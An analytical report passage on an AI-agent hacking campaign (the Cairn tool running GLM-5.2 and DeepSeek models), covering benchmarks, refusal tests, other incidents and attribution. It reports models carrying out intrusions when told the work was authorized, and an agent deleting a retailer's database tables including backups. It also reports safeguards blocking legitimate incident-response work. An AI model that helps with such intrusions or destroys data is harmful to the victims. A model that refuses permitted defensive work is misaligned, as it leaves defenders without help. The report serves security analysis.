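Attackers' files can also give an incomplete list of targets. Unit 42 said the exposed server in the July campaign gave it only "a peek" at the choice of targets. The phrase "at least 19" suggests that the team faced a similar limit with Cairn. Any false claims of success by the agents would make the count of 10 too high, and any activity Unit 42 could not see would make it too low. Outsiders cannot tell which effect was larger.

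### The victims' silence

No victim is publicly known to have confirmed or disputed the account. EconoTimes quoted none of the unnamed victims, and an organization that recognized itself in the description had little to gain from saying so.

It is also unclear whether all of the organizations know about the attacks. Greig reports that Amazon worked with a government partner to notify the universities in its case, and declined to name them or their country. Unit 42 may also have notified the organizations in its case. If it did, some of them could have confirmed what the logs showed, and the figure of 10 would be based on more than the attackers' own records.

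The union is the most likely source of public confirmation. Every US state has a law that requires organizations to tell people about certain breaches of their personal data. Many of these laws cover only sensitive details such as Social Security numbers, and some apply only if someone acquired the data, not if they merely had access to it. The union might therefore not have to notify anyone, depending on what the records contained and what its own investigation found.

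If the union sent notices, they might not mention Cairn, Unit 42 or AI, since such letters often give few details about how a break-in happened. A notice from a teachers' union about an intrusion in August or September 2026 that affected close to a million people would still be strong evidence that the log's largest claim was correct.

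## The AI models used and what tests show about them

According to Mirko Zorz, the attackers used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 for 13 of the 25 operations, DeepSeek V4 Flash for eight and DeepSeek V4 Pro for four. They told the language models that the work was authorized, and none refused.

### The switch from Flash to Pro

Pro is the more capable and more expensive of the two DeepSeek models. The attackers appear to have compared them, using Pro to retry targets that had withstood attacks that used Flash.

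These attacks are a poor comparison of the two models because the operator used Pro on targets where Flash had already failed. Pro could therefore have failed more often than Flash and still been better. The operator may also have helped Pro by passing on what Flash had found or by writing a clearer goal. And because language models make some of their choices at random, Flash might have succeeded on a second attempt. A controlled comparison would run both models several times on the same targets with the same starting information.

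The press accounts do not report whether Pro got in where Flash had failed. Unit 42 could not link every operation to a target, as EconoTimes noted, so the counts do not give a success rate for any of the three models. The attackers used GLM-5.2 most, which could mean that it worked best or only that they had set it up first.

### CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2

CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, published its assessment of GLM-5.2 in July 2026, shortly before the attacks began. CAISI tested the version that anyone can download, running it on its own cloud servers rather than through Z.ai's service. It warned that hosted versions might behave differently, especially in tests of safeguards.

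CAISI used two main hacking benchmarks. CTF-Archive contains 285 difficult "capture the flag" problems, in which the solver must exploit a weakness to find hidden text. ExploitBench uses 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and must turn the flaw into a working attack. There are 16 possible effects, from crashing the program to running the attacker's own code, and the model's score is the share it achieves across all the flaws.

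CAISI had published a similar evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May. The table combines scores from the two reports.

| Model | CTF-Archive | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71% | 41% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 66% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46% | no score given |
| GLM-5.2 | 39% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32% (estimate) | no score given |

CAISI switched off the outer layer of safeguards on GPT-5.5, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 to measure the models' maximum capabilities. The versions sold to the public might refuse some of this work.

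CAISI also combined these scores with results from older hacking tests, using a method that psychologists developed for exams. It gave each model an ability *a* and each task a difficulty *d*, and assumed that the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d)), so a model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released about four months earlier. Its overall ability, which also covers software, science and mathematics, was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about six months before GLM-5.2. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model at its release, both overall and at hacking.

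Most of these problems are much harder than what the attackers needed to do. An agent can try a default password without being able to exploit a browser engine, so a model that scores low on ExploitBench may still be able to break into an organization with weak passwords.

Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, described a test that more closely resembled the campaign. The security company Semgrep measured how well AI systems detected insecure direct object references, one of the flaws that the attackers exploited. GLM-5.2 got an F1 score of about 39 percent, against 32 to 37 percent for Claude Code. An F1 score falls both when a model misses real flaws and when it reports false ones. False reports waste a programmer's time, but they matter less to an attacker, because an agent can test each reported flaw by trying to exploit it.

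Sivesind's main claim is that GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Mythos at finding bugs. On ExploitBench, which measures the separate skill of exploiting them, Mythos Preview scored more than two and a half times as high as GLM-5.2.

### Tests of DeepSeek V4

CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models and performed similarly to GPT-5. DeepSeek reported results level with those of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old at the time. CAISI's estimate is more reliable because CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance and included some whose questions are not public.

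V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 on CAISI's scale of overall ability. Every additional 200 points roughly triples a model's odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high. If V4 Pro solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it more than 90 percent of the time.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro on hacking alone. In its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best models released four months earlier, and V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before V4 Pro. Each model had five attempts at each task.

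AISI also tested the models on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, while V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the best hacking models even when it was released. The exercise starts after the attacker has gained access to the network, so the results have little bearing on the password guessing and sign-up flaws in the Cairn campaign. They are more relevant to what the agents might have done next at the semiconductor company, although the simulation has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

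These models are cheap to run. AISI estimated that an attempt on a simulated network using 100 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro at the developers' prices. If all 25 operations had used that many tokens, and Flash had cost no more than Pro, the attackers would have paid a little over $600 in total. Opus 4.6, at about $85 a run, would have cost them around $2,100. Nobody has published how many tokens the attackers used, but a difference of this size would hardly matter to an intelligence service, so price alone probably doesn't explain the choice of models.

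Neither CAISI nor AISI reported results for V4 Flash, the model used in eight of the operations. The programmer Simon Willison cited a general intelligence index from the firm Artificial Analysis, on which the 31 July version of Flash scored 50, below GLM-5.2. The index is not a hacking test, and the attackers may have used an earlier version of Flash.

Zhipu has since released a stronger model, GLM-5.3. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the security research firm Irregular found that the model completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model. Counting a single success is a lenient test of reliability, but it is relevant to real attacks because an attacker can keep trying.

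### When the models refuse

CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2's safeguards had mixed results. The model refused most of 30 requests for hacking help that clearly stated a malicious or unauthorized purpose. It still refused most of them when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get around a model's restrictions. But it never refused during 10 ExploitBench tasks, in which it worked as an agent for up to 300 messages.

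Only the first test included an openly stated bad purpose. The attackers presented their work as legitimate, so GLM-5.2's lack of refusals is roughly what one would expect from CAISI's results. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that SaferAI, a nonprofit, also found no refusals when it gave GLM-5.2 offensive hacking tasks. This is consistent with CAISI's results if SaferAI's tasks did not include a stated criminal purpose.

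CAISI's May report on V4 Pro contains no safeguard results. AISI found that V4 Pro occasionally refused short tasks, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a finished program operates), but did not keep refusing when AISI repeated them. Similar refusals could have occurred in the campaign without anyone counting them, because Cairn can give unfinished work to another agent.

CAISI also tested whether outsiders could hijack the model with instructions hidden in emails, calendar entries or documents. None of the publicly available attacks worked on GLM-5.2. Attacks that CAISI developed by automated search took longer to succeed against it than against other open-weight models, but not as long as against the American closed models. This resistance protects ordinary users, but would also make it harder for a target to stop an attacking agent by planting misleading text on a server.

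### What open weights change

A developer can close the accounts of people who misuse its service, filter their requests, or withdraw the model. Sivesind reported that the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every user, and that Anthropic did so within hours.

No such order could have removed GLM-5.2 from circulation, because Z.ai does not control copies that run elsewhere. AISI describes this loss of control as permanent, since people can keep and share the copies. Someone who has the weights can also alter the model to stop it from refusing. CAISI's refusal tests covered only what people could get by rewording a request, so CAISI treats the results as a minimum estimate of how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2.

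Open weights also have advantages for honest users. AISI points out that a company can run such a model without sending data to the developer, and that the developer cannot later change or withdraw the company's copy.

### Hosted service or private copy

It is unclear from the press accounts whether the attackers used hosted services or ran their own copies of the models. Unit 42 may know which they did, because Cairn's configuration files would show the address of each model. The models could have run somewhere other than the Hong Kong server that hosted Cairn.

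GLM-5.2 can be downloaded, but its 744 billion parameters make a private copy inconvenient to run. In the compressed format that CAISI used, each parameter takes up about one byte, so the parameters alone need about 744 gigabytes of memory. CAISI ran the model on data-center chips, although Sivesind writes that anyone can run it on consumer-grade hardware. A small team could rent a suitable server, but running three models this way would have taken more work than opening accounts with hosting companies. The attackers therefore seem somewhat more likely to have used hosted services, though an intelligence service would have good reason to keep its requests out of somebody else's records.

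Companies other than Z.ai and DeepSeek also host these models, so the attackers could have used a service that neither developer could monitor. They could also have run the models on stolen computing power. Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds*, reported that other China-linked hackers had done this on their victims' cloud systems, which reduced outside monitoring.

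Whether the attackers used the companies' services or private copies of the models affects who could have stopped the campaign. If they had accounts with Z.ai and DeepSeek, those companies could have noticed the activity, since at least one operation ran for more than 50 hours, and they may still have records of it. In that case, the lack of refusals would also mean that any filters on the services had failed. If the attackers ran private copies, the only safeguard would have been the models' own training, which the attackers could have weakened beforehand.

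### Requests that look the same from both sides

Weak refusals made the campaign easier. If the models had refused, the attackers could have reworded the tasks, altered a private copy of a model or found another, but each would have taken time. Frequent refusals would also have undermined the main advantage of agents, which is that they can work for hours without supervision.

Security testers ask models for much the same things as attackers do, and Snorre found that some testers apparently use Cairn too. A model receives only text, so it cannot easily check a user's claim that the system's owner has agreed to the testing.

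Stricter safeguards can also obstruct people responding to an attack. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, was investigating a break-in that The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* described as an accidental attack from OpenAI. The staff wanted a model to analyze records of the intruder's commands, but the commercial models they tried first blocked the requests. The company complained in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) quoted the company's remark that "the attacker was bound by no usage policy". Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead, and said the analysis took hours rather than the usual days.

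The Batch, whose team is led by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, also reported that safeguards on Claude Fable 5 had flagged the team's request for a security scan of its own software.

Developers can get around this problem by checking the customer instead of the request. Anthropic initially gave Mythos only to organizations it had vetted, for defensive work, and their number eventually reached about 200. A spy with a forged contract would find such a check harder to pass than a tester with a real one. But the check works only if the developer controls access, so Z.ai could apply it to customers of its own service and not to people who had already downloaded GLM-5.2.

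## What other investigations of AI-run attacks found

At least five other security teams have reported attackers using Cairn. Gambit Security, NorForge and SOCRadar investigated criminals who wanted payment data, while Google and Amazon reported attacks on aerospace companies and universities. Most of these teams worked from the attackers' files, as Unit 42 apparently did, but some could also check the files against stolen data or ask the victims.

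### Attacks on online shops and payment companies

Gambit published *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) on 22 September 2026, seven weeks before Unit 42 published its findings. Gambit had recovered an operator's staging server, the machine used to prepare attacks and store the results. The operator used three open-source tools: Strix to look for weaknesses, Cairn to try to exploit them, and an agent called Hermes to manage the campaign. Between 10 and 15 September, the operator started 105 Cairn projects and compromised at least 27 companies "to varying degrees". The operator had taken more than 600,000 unexpired card records from two companies.

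Gambit had better evidence than logs alone, because the stolen data was on the server and the team found the attacker's card-stealing code on shops' websites. Where it could not check a breach this way, it relied on the AI's claims together with the logged responses from the victims' servers. Gambit justified this by noting that the claims it could check were accurate. This gives some support for trusting Cairn's logs in the campaign Unit 42 reported. The support is limited because a false claim of a breach leaves no stolen data to find, so it would have been among the claims Gambit could not check. The operator had also deleted 57 of the 105 projects before Gambit could read them.

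The $25 in Sela's title is the average cost of a scan according to the operator's own accounts, which list 101 completed scans averaging $25.46 and ranging from about $3 to $79. Not every scan led to a break-in, so the average cost per breached company must have been higher. Gambit put the operator's total spending on AI models at $12,000 to $18,000 over about seven weeks.

Reed (2026) reports in *SecBlog Weekly 013* that an agent cleaning up after an attack deleted 180 database tables at a bicycle retailer, including backup tables. The operator probably had not intended this damage, which makes it somewhat more plausible that the attackers overwrote the ballot document at the standards body by accident.

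Gambit's report prompted Snorre to search for the exposed panels that NorForge described on 19 October. The largest group, which ran 14 of the panels, gave its instructions in Chinese and mostly attacked organizations in the United States, Japan and Australia. Arghire (2026) reported in *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations* that at least three separate attackers were using Cairn.

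Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026) reported that the attackers had tried to breach more than 1,200 sites. NorForge estimated that about 10 percent of the projects succeeded and that projects, including failed ones, cost about $5 each. These estimates imply a cost of about $50 per success, but NorForge could not see how many tokens the agents had used, and the groups had different standards for calling a project complete. Successful projects in the largest group took just under 23 hours on average.

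NorForge's case is also one of the few in which victims have spoken publicly. Radar Digital reported that Reuters had contacted several of them. Deere, which makes farm machinery, said it had taken corrective measures and found no evidence that anyone had accessed sensitive information. The appliance maker SharkNinja confirmed an incident on a separate product-support website. Cummins, an engine manufacturer, was investigating a possible attack on a page run by a supplier. These responses support NorForge's claim that the attacks were real, but suggest that "breaching a company" can mean getting into a minor website separate from its main systems.

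Gambit and NorForge may have counted some of the same victims, since both found Chinese-speaking criminals attacking online shops with Cairn in the same period. Adding the 27 companies to NorForge's 100 or more sites could overstate the damage.

The most recent Cairn case is from 30 November. ThreatRoundup's *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Cards From Payment Processors for $3 a Target* (2026) summarized an investigation by the security company SOCRadar, which had found another operator's server open to the internet. Between 17 and 25 November, this operator ran Strix against 26 payment and affiliate companies and took card numbers from three payment processors. Just over half of the cards had not expired. SOCRadar has only medium confidence that Cairn's agents extracted the card numbers, so the case is better evidence about AI agents in general than about Cairn.

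### Attacks on aerospace companies and universities

Google reported in mid-November that it had seen Cairn used in intrusions at American aerospace companies. Greig and Reed both mention the finding, but neither says how many companies were involved or how Google knew. Reed treats it only as confirmation that attackers use Cairn. The choice of sector is interesting because Snorre had found only financial motives on the exposed panels a month earlier.

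Amazon published a much fuller account on 20 November. It had found the operator's open Cairn panel on 10 September, two days after the attacks began. The campaign lasted about 48 hours and targeted universities in East Asia, outside mainland China. The operator supplied a list of server addresses and the goal of getting "shell access", the ability to type commands on a machine.

The agents failed for almost a day. They spent 16 hours and 148 actions on one university's database server, which did not require a login. Zeljka Zorz lists several methods they used to try to turn access to the database into control of the whole machine. They also tried Log4Shell, a famous flaw from 2021, on another program there. They then spent more than six hours guessing passwords without success, using names collected from staff directories, laboratory websites, archived pages and research papers.

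The agents finally got in through a medical imaging program. Amazon did not name it, but Reed inferred that it was MONAI Label, an open-source server that research teams use to label medical scans and train imaging models. The inference is safe because MONAI Label's maintainers published an advisory about the same kind of flaw two days before Amazon's report, and credited Amazon's disclosure account with reporting it.

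MONAI Label did not require a login by default. It also did not check that uploaded files stayed in the upload folder, so an outsider could write files elsewhere on the server. The agents first wrote files through this flaw about 11 minutes after they first looked at the program's interface.

Some coverage made this sound faster than it was. Reed criticized a headline in the trade publication Dark Reading for saying that the agents had gained root access, meaning full control of the server, in 11 minutes. The agents gained that access in a later session, when they used the same flaw to make the server run their own program. The 11 minutes also exclude the 22 hours or more that the agents had spent on targets where they made no progress. An operator who wanted access to any university on the list waited about a day, which is still fast for an attack that depended on an unknown flaw.

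### What Amazon saw and what it inferred

Amazon could follow the break-in at the first university step by step on the panel, but it had much less evidence about the break-in at a second university. In a later session, the operator gave the agents a tunnel, a connection that carries traffic into a closed network, and told them to attack other machines there. Because the second university ran the same imaging software, Amazon believes the attacker had used the same flaw to get in and set up the tunnel, but it has not confirmed this, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026). The attacker could also have used a stolen password to set up the tunnel.

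If Amazon is right, the operator may have broken into the second university by hand or with another tool, since the panel apparently had no record of the agents doing it. In that case, a person would have reused a flaw the agents found. Counting only what agents do themselves would miss this benefit to an attacker.

Amazon also inferred with high confidence that the flaw was a zero-day, because it found no earlier fix, advisory or mention of it. Another attacker could still have known about the flaw and kept it secret, but the agents could not have looked it up if nobody had published it.

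### Fixing MONAI Label

MONAI Label's maintainers fixed the flaw in its source code on 19 October. But most users install finished releases, and The Hacker News found on 21 November that the newest release, version 0.8.5 from 2024, still had the flaw. The maintainers released a corrected version, 0.8.6, the next day, Reed reported. That was 73 days after Amazon found the attacker's panel.

The advisory came out on 18 November, four days before the first finished release that fixed the flaw. The corrected source code had already been public for a month, and a skilled reader could have worked out the flaw from the change.

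On 23 November the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities. Constantin (2026) reported in *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* that federal agencies had until 26 November to fix it. That deadline does not apply to universities in East Asia, or to American universities and hospitals, which seem more likely than most federal agencies to use such software. Reed noted that CISA did not say whose attacks had led it to list the flaw, so the listing does not independently confirm Amazon's account.

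### More attacks or more complex ones

Unit 42 concluded that AI raised the volume and coverage of attacks but not their complexity, Mirko Zorz reported. Amazon's zero-day is the hardest case to reconcile with that conclusion, and whether the two are consistent depends on what "complex" means.

It passes if the word refers to the type of flaw. Reed calls the mistake in MONAI Label a basic failure to check what users submit, and programmers have known about such mistakes for decades. The server was also open to anyone who could reach it. The agents tried at least one harder technique, corrupting the memory of the database server program, but it failed. On this evidence, they could find a simple mistake that nobody had noticed in a specialized program, but could not break a widely used program in a way that takes more expertise. This is limited evidence from a single campaign, though, and a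 better model might get a different result.

The agents' success with MONAI Label also shows why the volume of attacks is hard to separate from the discovery of new flaws. Universities run many small research programs that few attackers would bother to study, because a flaw in one would give access to only a few networks. These programs become worth trying when an attempt costs a few dollars and takes hardly any of a person's time. Agents that try every program they come across will sometimes be the first to examine one closely, and some of those programs will have simple flaws that nobody has reported. Trying more programs can therefore turn up zero-days even if the agents are no more skillful than an ordinary human attacker.

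Unit 42's conclusion is less convincing if "complex" refers to the number of steps an attacker has to connect. In one Cairn project that Sela describes, the agents got into a shop's database through its login page, read the one-time codes meant to protect accounts, reached the administrators' pages and took full control of the server. They then used a password from shared storage to get into the company's blog. The attack had at least ten steps. None was new, and a skilled person could have done the same, but Sela thinks most human attackers would not have kept up this level of patience and creativity.

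Other investigators have mostly agreed with Unit 42. ThreatRoundup describes the methods in SOCRadar's case as "nothing exotic", and they included trivial passwords and keys left in public code. The operator in that case also generated about 129.6 million combinations of user names and passwords, but none produced a successful login in the surviving logs. CrowdStrike, an American security company, said agents had let a small team of attackers using the Artex tool pursue more targets without changing the team's basic mission.

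### Comparing the breach counts

The attacks in CrowdStrike's Artex case and Unit 42's July case look much less successful than the Cairn campaign. In the Artex case, a group that CrowdStrike considers Chinese state-sponsored targeted more than 200 organizations from 17 October, including foreign ministries, telecommunications companies and American defense and semiconductor organizations. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reported that CrowdStrike had confirmed activity after a break-in at nine of them. In the July case, the attacker used an agent that ran on DeepSeek to try to exploit more than 460 targets. Unit 42 confirmed that the attacker took data from three.

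| Case | Targets | Confirmed breaches | What counted as a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 42, Cairn | at least 19 organizations | 10 | unauthorized access or retrieval of data |
| Unit 42, July | more than 460 targets | 3 | data taken |
| CrowdStrike, Artex | more than 200 organizations | 9 | activity after a break-in |

The share of targets breached was at most 53 percent in the Cairn campaign, less than 5 percent for Artex and less than 1 percent in the July case. The difference doesn't mean that Cairn works more than ten times as well as Artex.

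The July figure does not measure the AI's success, because the attacker carried out the three thefts by hand. The agent was also bound to fail often, because it picked a product with a known flaw and then looked for vulnerable copies anywhere. For one product it found 25,209 systems in China, sampled about 100 and checked roughly 40. Three were running vulnerable versions, but the attack needed a form that outsiders could use without logging in, and the agent found no such form.

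The Cairn operators instead picked an organization and let the agents look for any weakness in it, for more than two days in at least one case. An attacker who looks for many weaknesses in each target will usually get into a larger share of targets than an equally skilled attacker who tries the same weakness on hundreds of them.

The counts also depend on the definitions used. In the July case, Unit 42 also confirmed that the attacker had run commands on 11 servers used for data analysis. That is surely unauthorized access, so the count would be 14, or about 3 percent, under the definition in the November report. CrowdStrike's definition is stricter than the one Unit 42 used for Cairn, because it requires the attacker to have done something after getting in. The defense-policy program whose sign-up page gave out 500 user records might not have qualified under CrowdStrike's definition.

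Even within a single case, the success rate can depend on what counts as a success. SOCRadar found that the operator it investigated had taken card data from three companies. It also confirmed some exposure at five more and access to a system at another. If all nine were among the 26 companies that the operator had assessed with Strix, the success rate was 12 percent counting only the card thefts and 35 percent counting all nine.

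The Artex figure is probably low because CrowdStrike published its analysis on 29 October, 12 days after the campaign began, when some break-ins may still have been under way or undiscovered. CrowdStrike also found that the attackers had tried passwords or looked for credentials at 12 or more other organizations. A human operator directed the Artex agents, including inside the networks, which makes the comparison harder still.

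Even two criminal groups that both used Cairn against online shops had different success rates. Gambit's figures of 27 companies and 105 projects would give a rate of about 26 percent, compared with NorForge's estimate of 10 percent. Gambit's operator sometimes ran Strix first and passed the results to Cairn, so Cairn may have had less left to do. A fair comparison would need the same targets, the same starting information and the same definition of success.

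### Which attackers investigators can see

NorForge, Amazon, SOCRadar and, in the July case, Unit 42 all found attackers who had left a panel or a server open to the internet. Investigators learn a great deal from such mistakes, but the attackers who make them may not be typical, so these cases may give a skewed picture of AI-run attacks.

Snorre assumed that the exposed panels seemed to belong only to criminals because attackers working for a government would know how to secure a dashboard. Amazon's case suggests that this is not always true, because the operator who attacked the universities left a panel open and appears to have wanted something other than money. More careful spies could still be using Cairn with panels that no one has found.

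The same effect could make Cairn look more popular than it is. Its users leave their panels open more often than users of similar tools do, so researchers who searched for open panels would report far more attacks with Cairn even if attackers used a better-protected tool just as often. The six reports show that several attackers use Cairn, but not what share of AI-run attacks involve it.

It is harder to say how the effect distorts estimates of what the agents can do. Careless operators may also choose targets and write goals poorly. If so, a more competent attacker would get better results from the same software. But an attacker with a well-hidden server and a skilled team might have less need for a free, general-purpose tool.

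One advantage of exposed logs over evidence from victims is that they also show failed attacks. Companies call in investigators after a break-in but may never notice an attempt that failed, so investigators who work only from such calls would see almost only successes. Amazon knows about the 148 useless actions and the 30,000 failed guesses because it could read the attacker's own records. Investigators who had started at the university with the imaging server would probably have reported that the agents got in within minutes.

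## The evidence on who was behind the campaign

Mirko Zorz quotes Unit 42 as having "moderate confidence that this activity represents China-nexus intelligence collection". EconoTimes reported that Unit 42 also said the evidence did not confirm that the Chinese government was involved. Unit 42 did not mention China in its title or one-line summary. Jones wrote of a "suspected China-nexus threat group", but the article's headline left out "suspected".

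News stories can easily confuse four claims: that the attackers wrote Chinese, that they were connected with China, that they were spying, and that a government directed them. None of these implies the others. A Chinese speaker may live in Malaysia, a hacker in China may be stealing card numbers, and a spy may work for a company that wants a competitor's designs. Unit 42's judgment covers the connection with China and the spying.

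### What "moderate confidence" means

Unit 42's published attribution rules follow the US intelligence community's standard for wording judgments, in which a confidence level describes the quality of the evidence. Moderate confidence generally means that the information is plausible and comes from credible sources, but is not good enough or well enough corroborated for high confidence. Analysts express probability separately, with words such as "likely", so "moderate confidence" doesn't translate into a figure such as 60 percent.

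Unit 42 also gave a single confidence level for two claims, that the attackers were connected with China and that they were spying, so readers cannot tell which it considered weaker. In another case, CL-UNK-1068, it rated the claims separately, with high confidence that the attackers were Chinese and moderate-to-high confidence that they were mainly spying. It based the first judgment on the origin of their tools, traces of language in configuration files, and a long history of attacks on critical infrastructure in Asia. The Cairn operations took place within two months, too short a time to establish such a history.

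### What the label CL-STA-1238 adds

"CL" stands for "cluster" and "STA" for "state-backed motivation", according to Unit 42's *It's All in the Name*. The other tags are CRI for crime, MIX for a mixture and UNK for unknown. The number only shows the order in which Unit 42 created its clusters.

The STA tag records a hypothesis about the attackers' motivation, so Unit 42 can use it without having confirmed that a government was involved. But someone who sees only the tag, for example in a list of threats, could easily mistake the hypothesis for a finding. The system also has no tag for spying on behalf of a private company.

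Unit 42 was more cautious in labeling CL-UNK-1068. It chose the "unknown" tag because it could not fully rule out crime, even though it was more confident in its attribution of that activity than in its attribution of the Cairn campaign. The analysts may have thought the Cairn targets were harder to explain as crime, or they may not apply the tags consistently.

A cluster is the lowest of Unit 42's three levels of attribution. Analysts usually need at least two related events to create one, but they do not need to know who was responsible. Before they promote a cluster to a temporary threat group, they normally observe it for at least six months and must be confident that a single actor is behind it. They give a group a permanent name only when they have high confidence and strong evidence from several reliable sources.

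CL-STA-1238 was therefore probably at the lowest level in November even if the logs were good, although Unit 42 makes exceptions when it has an unusually large amount of good data. Attribution can take much longer than six months. Unit 42 described the Bookworm malware in 2015 and finished linking it to a named group, Stately Taurus, in 2025.

### The Chinese-language instructions

The instructions are good evidence that whoever wrote them knew Chinese, but it is less certain that the attackers wrote them. An attacker could have copied the text from another Cairn user or had a language model translate it in seconds. Someone using Chinese models might also expect them to follow Chinese instructions better.

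Deliberate deception seems less likely. The instructions were on the attackers' own server, where victims would not normally see them, so anyone who planted them as a false clue would have been counting on researchers to obtain the server's files. Hints typed by the operator during an operation would be better evidence than a prepared text, because people working quickly make slips and use abbreviations that are hard to imitate consistently.

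Even a native Chinese speaker may have no connection with China, since many people in Taiwan, Singapore and elsewhere write Chinese. Language is also very weak evidence of whether an attacker is a spy or a criminal. NorForge's largest group of Cairn users also wrote in Chinese, and Snorre concluded that it was after money.

### The Chinese models and the Hong Kong server

The attackers' choice of models is even weaker evidence. GLM-5.2 was capable and cheap and did not refuse the attackers' tasks, so a criminal in Brazil would have had the same reasons to choose it. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate its break-in, and the group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese government in 2025 used an American model, Claude. An attacker who wanted to look Chinese would only have to enter a Chinese model's address in Cairn's settings.

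The use of Chinese models also adds little to the language clue, because someone who reads Chinese is more likely to use them, so the two clues are not fully independent.

EconoTimes lists the language, the models and the targets as Unit 42's reasons for suspecting a connection with China. It doesn't mention the Hong Kong server, which appears in Mirko Zorz's article and which the attackers could have rented from abroad.

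Unit 42 is generally wary of IP addresses, the numbers that identify machines on the internet, as evidence. It rates the credibility of each piece of information from 1 ("confirmed") to 6 ("difficult to say"), and an IP address starts at 4 ("doubtfully true") because one address can host many unrelated services and its users can change quickly. Analysts can improve the rating if they have specific evidence. In this case they did, because the attackers' copy of Cairn was running on the server. That connects the server with the attacks but doesn't show that the attackers were in Hong Kong.

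Servers in the region are also common among users of similar tools. *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage*, a report by the threat-monitoring company Team Cymru, counted 21 internet addresses running CyberStrikeAI, another AI attack tool, between 20 January and 26 February 2026, many of them in China, Singapore or Hong Kong. If Cairn's users are similar, a Hong Kong server would fit a criminal or a legitimate tester about as well as a spy.

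### The choice of targets

The main evidence that the attackers were spying is therefore their choice of targets. Chip suppliers, defense organizations and human rights groups all interest Chinese intelligence, while a thief would have little reason to target all three.

Other cases show a similar pattern. *Researchers find Chinese hacking campaigns targeting AI firms, Asian governments* (Greig, 2026) described a Chinese group that posed as prominent economists and a former White House official to trick AI policy experts into giving up their passwords. The security company Proofpoint had previously seen the group target people at American and Japanese think tanks, defense contractors and universities. VPNCentral's *China-linked hackers target Asian governments, NATO state, journalists, and activists* summarized research by Citizen Lab, a group at the University of Toronto, on another set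 of attackers aligned with China. These attackers had targeted Uyghur, Tibetan, Taiwanese and Hong Kong activists living abroad, and journalists who covered those communities, since April 2025.

How strongly the Cairn targets point to China depends on what the four human rights and civil society organizations worked on, which the press accounts do not describe. Many governments and some companies would like semiconductor and defense secrets. China would be the obvious suspect if the four organizations worked on Tibet or Xinjiang, but not if they worked on prisons in Latin America.

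The attackers probably chose their targets deliberately rather than finding them by chance. Under Unit 42's rules, analysts should ask whether a shared weakness could explain why a set of victims was attacked, as it might if an attacker had searched the internet for one faulty product. The Cairn operators picked the targets before the agents looked for weaknesses, and the weaknesses differed from one organization to the next.

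Under the rules, analysts should also consider whether an attacker chose victims to frame somebody else. A convincing decoy used to take about as much work as a real attack. With Cairn, an operator can add one by typing a domain name and a goal, and the agents carry out the attack for a few dollars. A list of targets is therefore somewhat weaker evidence of motive than it was when people had to do the work. The semiconductor equipment supplier was probably not a decoy, since somebody had collected its VPN details and shared passwords beforehand.

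### An example of weighing the clues

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much each clue matters. Suppose that one in five attackers who use Cairn is a spy and the rest are criminals, so the odds that an attacker is a spy are 1 to 4, or 0.25. Each clue multiplies the odds by the chance of seeing it from a spy divided by the chance of seeing it from a criminal. The probability that the attacker is a spy is the resulting odds divided by one plus those odds.

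| Clue (all figures are illustrative) | Chance if a spy | Chance if a criminal | New odds of spying | Probability of spying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 0.25 | 20% |
| Instructions in Chinese | 60% | 50% | 0.30 | 23% |
| Targets mostly in chips, defense and civil society | 30% | 1% | 9 | 90% |
| A teachers' union also among the targets | 10% | 30% | 3 | 75% |

The language raises the probability that the attackers were spying by only three percentage points, while the targets raise it from 23 to 90 percent. If criminals would choose such targets 5 percent of the time, rather than the assumed 1 percent, the final probability would be about 38 percent instead of 75. The case for spying therefore depends much more on how rarely criminals attack organizations like these than on the language.

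The calculation also assumes that the clues are independent once the attacker's motive is known, so it leaves out the Chinese models and the Hong Kong server, which overlap too much with the language clue.

### How the teachers' union fits

Of the known victims, the teachers' union looks most like a criminal's target, because thieves can sell personal data and the union has no obvious connection with chips or weapons.

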